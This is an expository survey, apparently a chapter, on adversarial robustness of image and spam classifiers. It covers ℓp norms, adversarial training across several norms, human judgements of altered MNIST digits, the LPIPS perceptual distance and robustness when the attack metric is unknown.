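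The best cut-off for a loan depends on how much of the increase in applicants' scores makes them more likely to repay. Suppose again that applicants can add up to 50 points. If none of the added points make them more likely to repay, the best cut-off is 650. If half do, it is 625, since an applicant who goes from 575 to 625 then has a true score of 600. If all do, it is 600, and a lender that still requires 650 turns away applicants who started between 550 and 599 and could have become creditworthy.

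## Whether a small distance means the same content

A loan applicant who pays off her debts changes her true class along with her features. Robust accuracy is based on the assumption that changes up to a certain size never alter the true class. Whether this is true depends on the norm and the size limit. The norm also matters because a detector that resists small changes under one norm may fail against changes that are small under another.

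### Protection that doesn't carry over

Saralajew and colleagues attacked their prototype classifiers and two neural networks on MNIST. One network was ordinary, and Madry and colleagues had trained the other on adversarial images altered by up to 0.3 in ℓ∞ distance.

| | Ordinary network | Trained against ℓ∞ changes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 99% | 99% |
| Accuracy, ℓ∞ changes up to 0.3 | 0% | 93% |
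| Accuracy, up to 12 pixels changed | 73% | 1% |
| Median ℓ∞ change | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Median ℓ2 change | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Median number of pixels changed | 19 | 4 |

The training worked very well for the norm it was meant for. It didn't affect the size of the ℓ2 change needed to fool the network, and it made the network much easier to fool by changing a few pixels.

Protection under one norm may not carry over to another because their norm balls, the sets of all changes up to a given size, have different shapes. The ℓ∞ ball is a cube. With a radius of 0.3, it includes changing all 784 pixels by 0.3, which has an ℓ2 length of 8.4 and an ℓ1 size of 235, but it excludes changing a single pixel by 0.31. An ℓ1 ball is shaped more like a diamond, with points that reach far along each axis. With a radius of 4, it allows an attacker to switch four pixels fully from black to white, but if she spreads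 the change evenly over the whole image, she can alter each pixel by only 0.005. Training a network on changes inside the cube therefore never includes images with four pixels switched this way.

Resistance to ℓ∞ changes gives some protection against ℓ2 changes, but not much. A change with an ℓ2 length of 0.3 can't alter any pixel by more than 0.3, so a detector that resists all ℓ∞ changes up to 0.3 also resists all ℓ2 changes up to 0.3. But attacks typically succeeded against both networks at an ℓ2 length of 1.5, which is five times as large.

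The trained network did worse than the ordinary one when only a few pixels changed, which the shapes don't explain. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, examined a network trained in the same way and found a likely reason. Its first layer had learned to filter out any brightness below about 0.3. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, and an attacker limited to ℓ∞ changes of 0.3 can't brighten them enough to pass this threshold. An attacker who can turn a few pixels fully white does pass it, and the network's loss then rises abruptly.

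Gradient attacks can also miss the network's weakness, because the gradient is zero for any pixel below the threshold. In Saralajew and colleagues' tests, one gradient attack needed a median ℓ2 change of 4.9 against the ℓ∞-trained network and 1.5 against the ordinary one. An attack that used only the network's answers needed 1.5 against the ℓ∞-trained network. A defender who ran only the gradient attack would have concluded that ℓ∞ training had more than tripled the ℓ2 change needed.

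### Resisting several norms at once

Tramèr and Boneh describe a simple task in which no detector can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes. Each input belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong feature, which equals the class with high probability and otherwise equals its opposite. The input also has many weak features, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean slightly above zero for class +1 and slightly below zero for class −1.

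Suppose there are 10,000 weak features with means of 0.02 or −0.02. A single one says almost nothing about the class, but the sign of their sum is right 97.7% of the time. A detector can rely on the strong feature or on the sum:

| Detector relies on | To imitate the other class, the attacker | ℓ∞ size | ℓ1 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong feature | moves it from 1 to −1 | 2 | 2 |
| The sum of the weak features | shifts each by 0.04 | 0.04 | 400 |

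The first detector resists small ℓ∞ changes and the second resists small ℓ1 changes, but Tramèr and Boneh prove that no detector resists both. If one attacker can make ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.04 and another ℓ1 changes of up to 2, any detector's average error against the two is at least 50%, no better than guessing.

The first attacker takes an input from class +1 and shifts its weak features so that they look like those of class −1. The second attacker takes an input from class −1 and reverses its strong feature. The two altered inputs have exactly the same probability distribution, with a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. Any answer the detector gives for such an input is therefore wrong for one of the two attackers.

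For linear detectors, the dual norm already implied such a conflict, because the best way to spread the weights depends on the norm used to measure the attack. The theorem extends the conflict to every possible detector, but only on artificial data. Tramèr and Boneh say it may not be inevitable on real data. They prove a similar result for ℓ∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts of an image. The rotations and shifts let an attacker hide the strong feature among the weak ones.

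They then trained networks against several kinds of change at once. For each training image, they ran one attack of each kind and trained on either all the resulting images or only the one with the highest loss. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker can choose, for each image, either an ℓ∞ change of up to 4/255 or an ℓ1 change of up to 2,000/255 (about 7.8).

| Training | Accuracy against the better of the two attacks |
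|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% |
| Against ℓ∞ only | 16.4% |
| Against ℓ1 only | 53.1% |
| Against both, using all altered images | 59.4% |
| Against both, using the worst altered image | 61.1% |

Training a single network against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks helped, but the network was less accurate than separate networks trained against each. The separate networks reached 71.0% under ℓ∞ attack and 66.2% under ℓ1 attack, so a single network that matched them could have reached 66.2% against both. The networks trained against both attacks classified all their training images correctly under attack, which suggests that they had partly memorised the images for lack of features that resist both kinds of change.

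The result on MNIST was much worse, though it is the easier dataset. Separate networks did well against ℓ1 changes of up to 10, ℓ2 changes of up to 2 and ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, but a network trained against all three got only about 50% of images right. It had again learned to ignore dim pixels, which hid the gradient from the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks used in training. The training loss therefore fell without a real gain in robustness to those attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) suggests that restarting the attacks from random points might lower Tramèr and Boneh's figures further, but Tramèr and Boneh report 20 to 40 restarts for their main gradient attacks.

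An attacker can also mix two kinds of change in one image, for example by using half of each allowance, and a detector that resists each kind separately may not resist the mixture. Against a linear detector, mixing gains the attacker nothing if both limits are ℓp norms, because the largest possible drop in the score is then an average of the largest drops each full allowance could achieve. On CIFAR-10, mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing ℓ∞ changes with rotations and shifts lowered it more, from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

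Voráček and Hein's Euclidean detector for MNIST, which uses trained prototypes, has an exact robust accuracy of 85.8% against an attacker who can choose between ℓ1 changes of up to 1, ℓ2 changes of up to 0.3 and ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1, even though they hadn't trained it to resist several norms. A neural network that Hein and another colleague had trained earlier for this purpose has a robust accuracy somewhere between 79.2% and 87.6%, so the prototypes have the better guarantee but may not be harder to fool.

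This doesn't contradict Tramèr and Boneh's result, because the limits are three to ten times smaller than theirs. There was also little trade-off between the three norms. Robust accuracy was 96.2% for the ℓ1 limit alone, 95.6% for the ℓ2 limit and 85.8% for the ℓ∞ limit. The combined figure was also 85.8%, so at these limits every image that an attacker could get past the detector under ℓ1 or ℓ2 was also vulnerable under ℓ∞.

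### When the true class changes inside the ball

All these results count a detector as right if it keeps its original answer. A bank might send the legitimate message "Please do not reply with your password". Replacing one letter turns it into "Please do now reply with your password", which is an attempt at fraud. If a filter accepts the first message and is proven to give the same answer after any single edit, it must accept the second too.

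In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) use the term "invariance-based adversarial examples" for inputs altered so that their true class changes but the classifier's answer doesn't. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, which changes the classifier's answer while preserving the true class.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain why no choice of radius prevents both kinds of error when the distance isn't aligned with the true classes. A distance is aligned if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Suppose an image of a 3 is at distance 4 from the nearest image of a different digit and at distance 6 from a slightly rotated copy of itself. A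 classifier that keeps its label only for changes smaller than 4 may get the rotated copy wrong, while one that keeps its label for all changes up to 6 will call the other digit a 3.

The ℓp norms clearly don't measure whether two photographs have the same content. Tramèr and colleagues pasted a pineapple over a goldfinch, which changed the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19. Random noise that changed the image by the same distance was too faint to see. A classifier should respond to the pineapple and ignore the noise, but a limit on ℓ2 distance can't separate them. The problem arises in any collection of photographs that includes small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small change.

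Finding an aligned distance is as hard as the classification task itself, because a defender who had one could classify every input without error by storing one example of each class and choosing the class of the nearest example. Perfect alignment therefore cannot be expected in general, but a robustness proof can be valid without it. A proof that covers only very small changes can be valid under a poorly aligned distance, as long as the true class stays the same within the radius it covers. Such a proof leaves out many larger changes that the classifier should also resist.

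### Asking people what they see

Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 MNIST test images for each norm and limit to find out how often the true class changes within the usual limits. For each image, their program slightly rotated and shifted training images of other digits and chose the result closest to the test image. For ℓ0, it then grouped the pixels that differed between the two images into patches and tried applying only some of the patches, to find a smaller change that would still produce a new digit. Changing only 20 pixels turned one 3 into a 5.

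One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand, using an editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered images. Tramèr and colleagues counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a new digit.

| Limit on the change | Made by program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, median of 25 pixels when successful | 55% | |
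| ℓ∞, up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

People had no such trouble with the unaltered digits. Everyone agreed on 98 of the 100, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

An ℓ∞ limit of 0.4 lets someone brighten a black pixel to 0.4 and darken a white one to 0.6, so strokes and background can end up nearly the same grey. A person with an image editor could then draw a different digit. At 0.3, the limit in most of the MNIST results above, this was much harder but still worked on about a quarter of the images.

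Next, they tested classifiers on the images that people had given a new label. The table shows how often each classifier agreed with people.

| Classifier | ℓ0 | ℓ∞ up to 0.3 | ℓ∞ up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS, a defence by Schott and colleagues | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS, another version of it | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Trained against ℓ∞ changes up to 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
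| Trained against ℓ2 changes up to 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

Every defended classifier agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did, including Binary-ABS, even though its reported robust accuracy for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.4 was 60%. The results for the 0.3 limit come from only about 20 images, so differences between the defences there mean little. The ordinary network also did badly on both kinds of ℓ∞ image. It did worse at the smaller limit, probably because a smaller change is less likely to alter a classifier's answer, even when it alters a person's.

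Proofs of robustness don't help either. Another group had certified a network to classify at least 87% of MNIST test images correctly under all ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.4. On the 100 images that the program had altered within this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time. Measured against people's labels, its accuracy was 63% on these images and 12% on the images altered by hand, about the rate of guessing among ten digits. These are also the shares of images on which people had not switched to a new label. The network seems to have kept its original answer, as certified, even when the digit had changed.

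A comparison of finished defences might reflect other differences between them, so Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks against increasingly large ℓ∞ changes, from 0 to 0.4. The larger the changes in training, the better the network resisted ordinary attacks and the less it agreed with people about the altered digits. Even training against changes below 0.1 had some of this effect. The loss of agreement also extended further beyond the training limit than the protection did. A network trained against changes of up to 0.3 had very little resistance to ordinary attacks at 0.4, but one trained against changes of up to 0.2 was worse than an undefended network on the altered digits at 0.3 and above.

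### How a classifier can be too robust and still score well

A classifier can ignore changes large enough to turn a 3 into a 5 and still get nearly every test image right, because the altered digits don't occur in the test set. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so crude features can identify them. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 predicts fairly well whether an MNIST digit is an 8, though it probably has little to do with whether a digit is an 8 in general. Changes of up to 0.4 in ℓ∞ norm don't alter this count much.

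Tramèr and colleagues show the same thing with an artificial task. The true class depends on the sign of one feature, which is 0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, which is 1 or −1, has almost no connection to the class in general but nearly always agrees with it in the tidied data. A classifier that uses the second feature resists ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.99 and scores almost perfectly on the tidied data. But a change of just over 0.5 to the first feature reverses the true class without changing the classifier's output.

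Making the training data more varied partly remedies this. When Tramèr and colleagues let the training attack rotate and shift the digits before adding ℓ∞ changes, the networks' labels matched people's more often. High robust accuracy also became harder to reach at large limits, which is desirable because reaching it there means getting some digits wrong. Networks trained against large changes still matched people's labels less often than an undefended network did.

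Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was then the only image dataset on which classifiers could resist fairly large changes. The limits commonly used for photographs were smaller, which made the problem less pressing, but some researchers had begun to train CIFAR-10 networks against ℓ∞ changes of 32/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images. In another, a change of 16/255 made a photograph of a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, while random noise of the same size had no meaning. High robust accuracy at 32/255 would therefore not be entirely desirable.

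### Distances modelled on human judgement

A better measure of similarity might reduce both kinds of error. Researchers who study image compression have developed many image-quality measures, which account for blockiness and contrast as well as the size of each pixel's change. Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2024), in *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, tested whether a defender could use such measures, together with the ℓp norms, to group similar attacks. If so, the defender could test a detector on only one attack from each group.

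One study ran 12 attacks in many configurations on 100 CIFAR-10 images and two networks, which gave 22,200 altered images per network. For each altered image, it recorded 12 distances from the original (four norms and eight image-quality measures), whether the attack succeeded, and whether either of two detectors caught it. Only a few attacks formed a group, mainly two that both search along the decision boundary using only the network's predictions. In most other cases, attacks with similar distances differed in how often they succeeded or how easily the detectors caught them. A successful defence against one attack is therefore weak evidence that it will stop another at the same distance, even when the image-quality measures are used alongside the norms.

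Another approach is to let a neural network judge the similarity. The best-known measure of this kind is LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, which another group proposed in 2018. It passes both images through a fixed network that was trained to recognise photographs, and compares what the network computes along the way:

1. At each chosen layer $l$, the network produces a list of numbers for each of $H_l\times W_l$ positions in the image.
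2. Each list is divided by its Euclidean length, which gives a list $\hat g^{(l)}_{h,w}$ of length 1.
3. The squared distances between the two images' lists are averaged over the positions and added up over the layers.

The result is

$$d(x,y)^2=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|\hat g^{(l)}_{h,w}(x)-\hat g^{(l)}_{h,w}(y)\big\|_2^2 .$$

The original version of LPIPS also multiplies the numbers by weights fitted to people's judgements of which images look alike. Voráček and Hein left the weights out to compare their results with those of Laidlaw and colleagues, who in 2021 trained a network on adversarial images limited by LPIPS. According to Voráček and Hein, LPIPS matches human perception better than distances between pixels do.

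Without the weights, LPIPS is the Euclidean distance between two long embeddings. A prototype detector normally has to convert a radius in the embedding to one in the image, by dividing it by the most that the network can stretch a change to the image. If the attack cost is itself the distance in the embedding, the methods for Euclidean prototypes apply directly. Voráček and Hein also made the guarantees much stronger by excluding some of the embeddings that the network can't produce. Not every embedding is possible, because each list in it has a fixed Euclidean length and no negative numbers.

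Their perceptual detector classified 80.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 49.2% for their pixel-based prototypes. At the LPIPS limit they used for comparison, they certified a robust accuracy of 40.5%. Laidlaw and colleagues' attack lowered the detector's accuracy only to 70.3%, so its true robust accuracy lies between 40.5% and 70.3%. The network that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained classified 71.6% of unaltered images correctly and at most 9.8% under attack.

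The same perceptual detector did badly against ordinary attacks on pixels.

| ℓ∞ limit | Accuracy | ℓ2 limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 49% | 0.14 | 51% |
| 2/255 | 23% | 0.25 | 29% |
| 4/255 | 2% | 0.5 | 5% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 1 | 0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues reported that training a network against LPIPS changes also protects it against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes. Voráček and Hein's detector resists LPIPS changes far better than that network does, but has almost none of this wider protection. That protection may therefore come from how Laidlaw and colleagues trained their network rather than from LPIPS, but Voráček and Hein leave the question open.

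### Attacking the distance itself

Together, these two results imply that LPIPS can assign a large distance to a small pixel change, though it is supposed to measure what people see. At least 40.5% of the test images are certified, meaning that no change within the LPIPS limit can alter the detector's answer. Yet ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, or at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel, altered the answer on every image. For the certified images, those changes must have been outside the LPIPS limit.

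This is unsurprising because LPIPS relies on a neural network that wasn't trained to resist attack. An attacker who can compute the network's gradient can search for a faint change that moves the embedding as far as possible. The rescaling in the second step may help the attacker, because it magnifies small changes wherever the network's list of numbers has a small norm, just as cosine does for embeddings with a small norm.

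appliedAI, a German AI organisation, reaches a similar conclusion in an article about comparing attacks. An ℓp norm can't be used to rank an attack that limits its changes in some other way, so a measure that agreed with human judgement would be very useful. But the article concludes that perceptual measures are unsuitable for this, because adversarial images can fool them.

LPIPS can also fail in the opposite direction, by giving a small distance to images with different content. If two different images have the same embedding, their LPIPS distance is zero, so LPIPS isn't a metric on images. Borji's noise-like pictures, whose features stayed close to those of ordinary photographs, show how different such images can look to a person. This is the more serious failure for a detector with a certificate in LPIPS, because the certificate then covers images that may show something else. Perceptual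 hashes have both weaknesses too.

A defender could limit how much a change in the pixels can alter the output of the network that computes the distance. Faint changes would then always be small in the perceptual distance, so a guarantee in that distance would imply one in pixels. The limit would not stop the network from placing very different images close together. The earlier results on Lipschitz training suggest that it may also reduce accuracy on photographs considerably.

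### When the defender doesn't know the metric

If no single distance is right, a defender may not know which one will limit an attacker. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) proves that for some tasks, a detector that works without this knowledge must be enormous, even though a small one would do if the defender knew the metric in advance.

Earlier work had shown that for some tasks no efficient classifier is robust, even when the metric is known. In one construction, each input contains its class as a single readable digit and again in a form that is robust to small changes but that no efficient method can learn to read. An ordinary classifier reads the digit and is always right on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can change the digit, leaving only the form that the classifier can't read. Döttling and colleagues wanted a task that is solvable under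 any one metric, so that only the uncertainty about the metric makes it hard.

The attack costs in their theorem are weighted Hamming distances, in which each feature has a weight and altering it by any amount adds that weight to the total. The attacker must keep the total below 1. Some features have weight 1, so she cannot alter them. With $n$ features, the others have weight $1/n$ each, so she can alter all of them at once. The features with weight 1 differ from one metric to another.

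A simplified version has three features, each an encrypted copy of the input's class with its own key. Two of the three are protected.

- If the defender knows which two, he stores the key to one of them. The attacker can't alter that copy, so the detector is always right.
- If he doesn't know but stores all three keys, the detector can decrypt every copy and take a majority vote. The attacker can alter only one copy, so this also works.
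- If he doesn't know and has room for only one key, the attacker finds out which copy the detector reads. She then chooses a metric that leaves this copy unprotected and replaces it with an encryption of the wrong class. The detector can't read the other two copies, so it gives the wrong answer every time.

The full construction has many more features, and the keys are extremely long. The attacker doesn't need the secret keys, because the encryption uses short public keys that let anyone encrypt but not decrypt. To find out which copies the detector reads, she reverses one copy at a time in many test inputs and checks whether the detector's accuracy changes. If it doesn't, she leaves that copy reversed and moves on to the next. As long as the detector reads fewer than half of the copies, some metric in the set leaves all the copies it reads unprotected.

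A defender might try to save space by storing only part of each key. Döttling and colleagues rule this out with a form of encryption in which anyone who can tell encryptions of the two classes apart must hold enough information to reconstruct the whole key. The keys are random, so they can't be compressed.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The detector has to be smaller than about half the keys together. Without a size limit, a defender could store all his training data and train a new detector once he learned the metric.
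- The attacker can query the finished detector, and she chooses the metric afterwards.
- The detector runs in a reasonable amount of time, and certain standard problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe.

Döttling and colleagues illustrate the gap in detector size between known and unknown metrics with 10,000 features and keys of $10^{10}$ bits. A detector of about $10^{10}$ bits is enough for a known metric. They put the minimum for an unknown metric at $2.5\times10^{12}$ bits, but their formula, a quarter of the number of features times the key length, gives $2.5\times10^{13}$.

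This obstacle differs from the one Tramèr and Boneh found. In their task, no detector of any size resists both norms, whereas here a large enough detector resists every metric in the set, and the only difficulty is storing what it needs. A compact detector can't be robust to an uncertain metric in tasks like the one Döttling and colleagues study, where every additional feature takes a great deal of storage, but the conflict is not fundamental, as they conclude. A spam filter with 200 word features can store all its weights in a few hundred numbers, so its designer doesn't have to choose in advance which few words to check, though he may still not know which ones a spammer can replace without losing her message.
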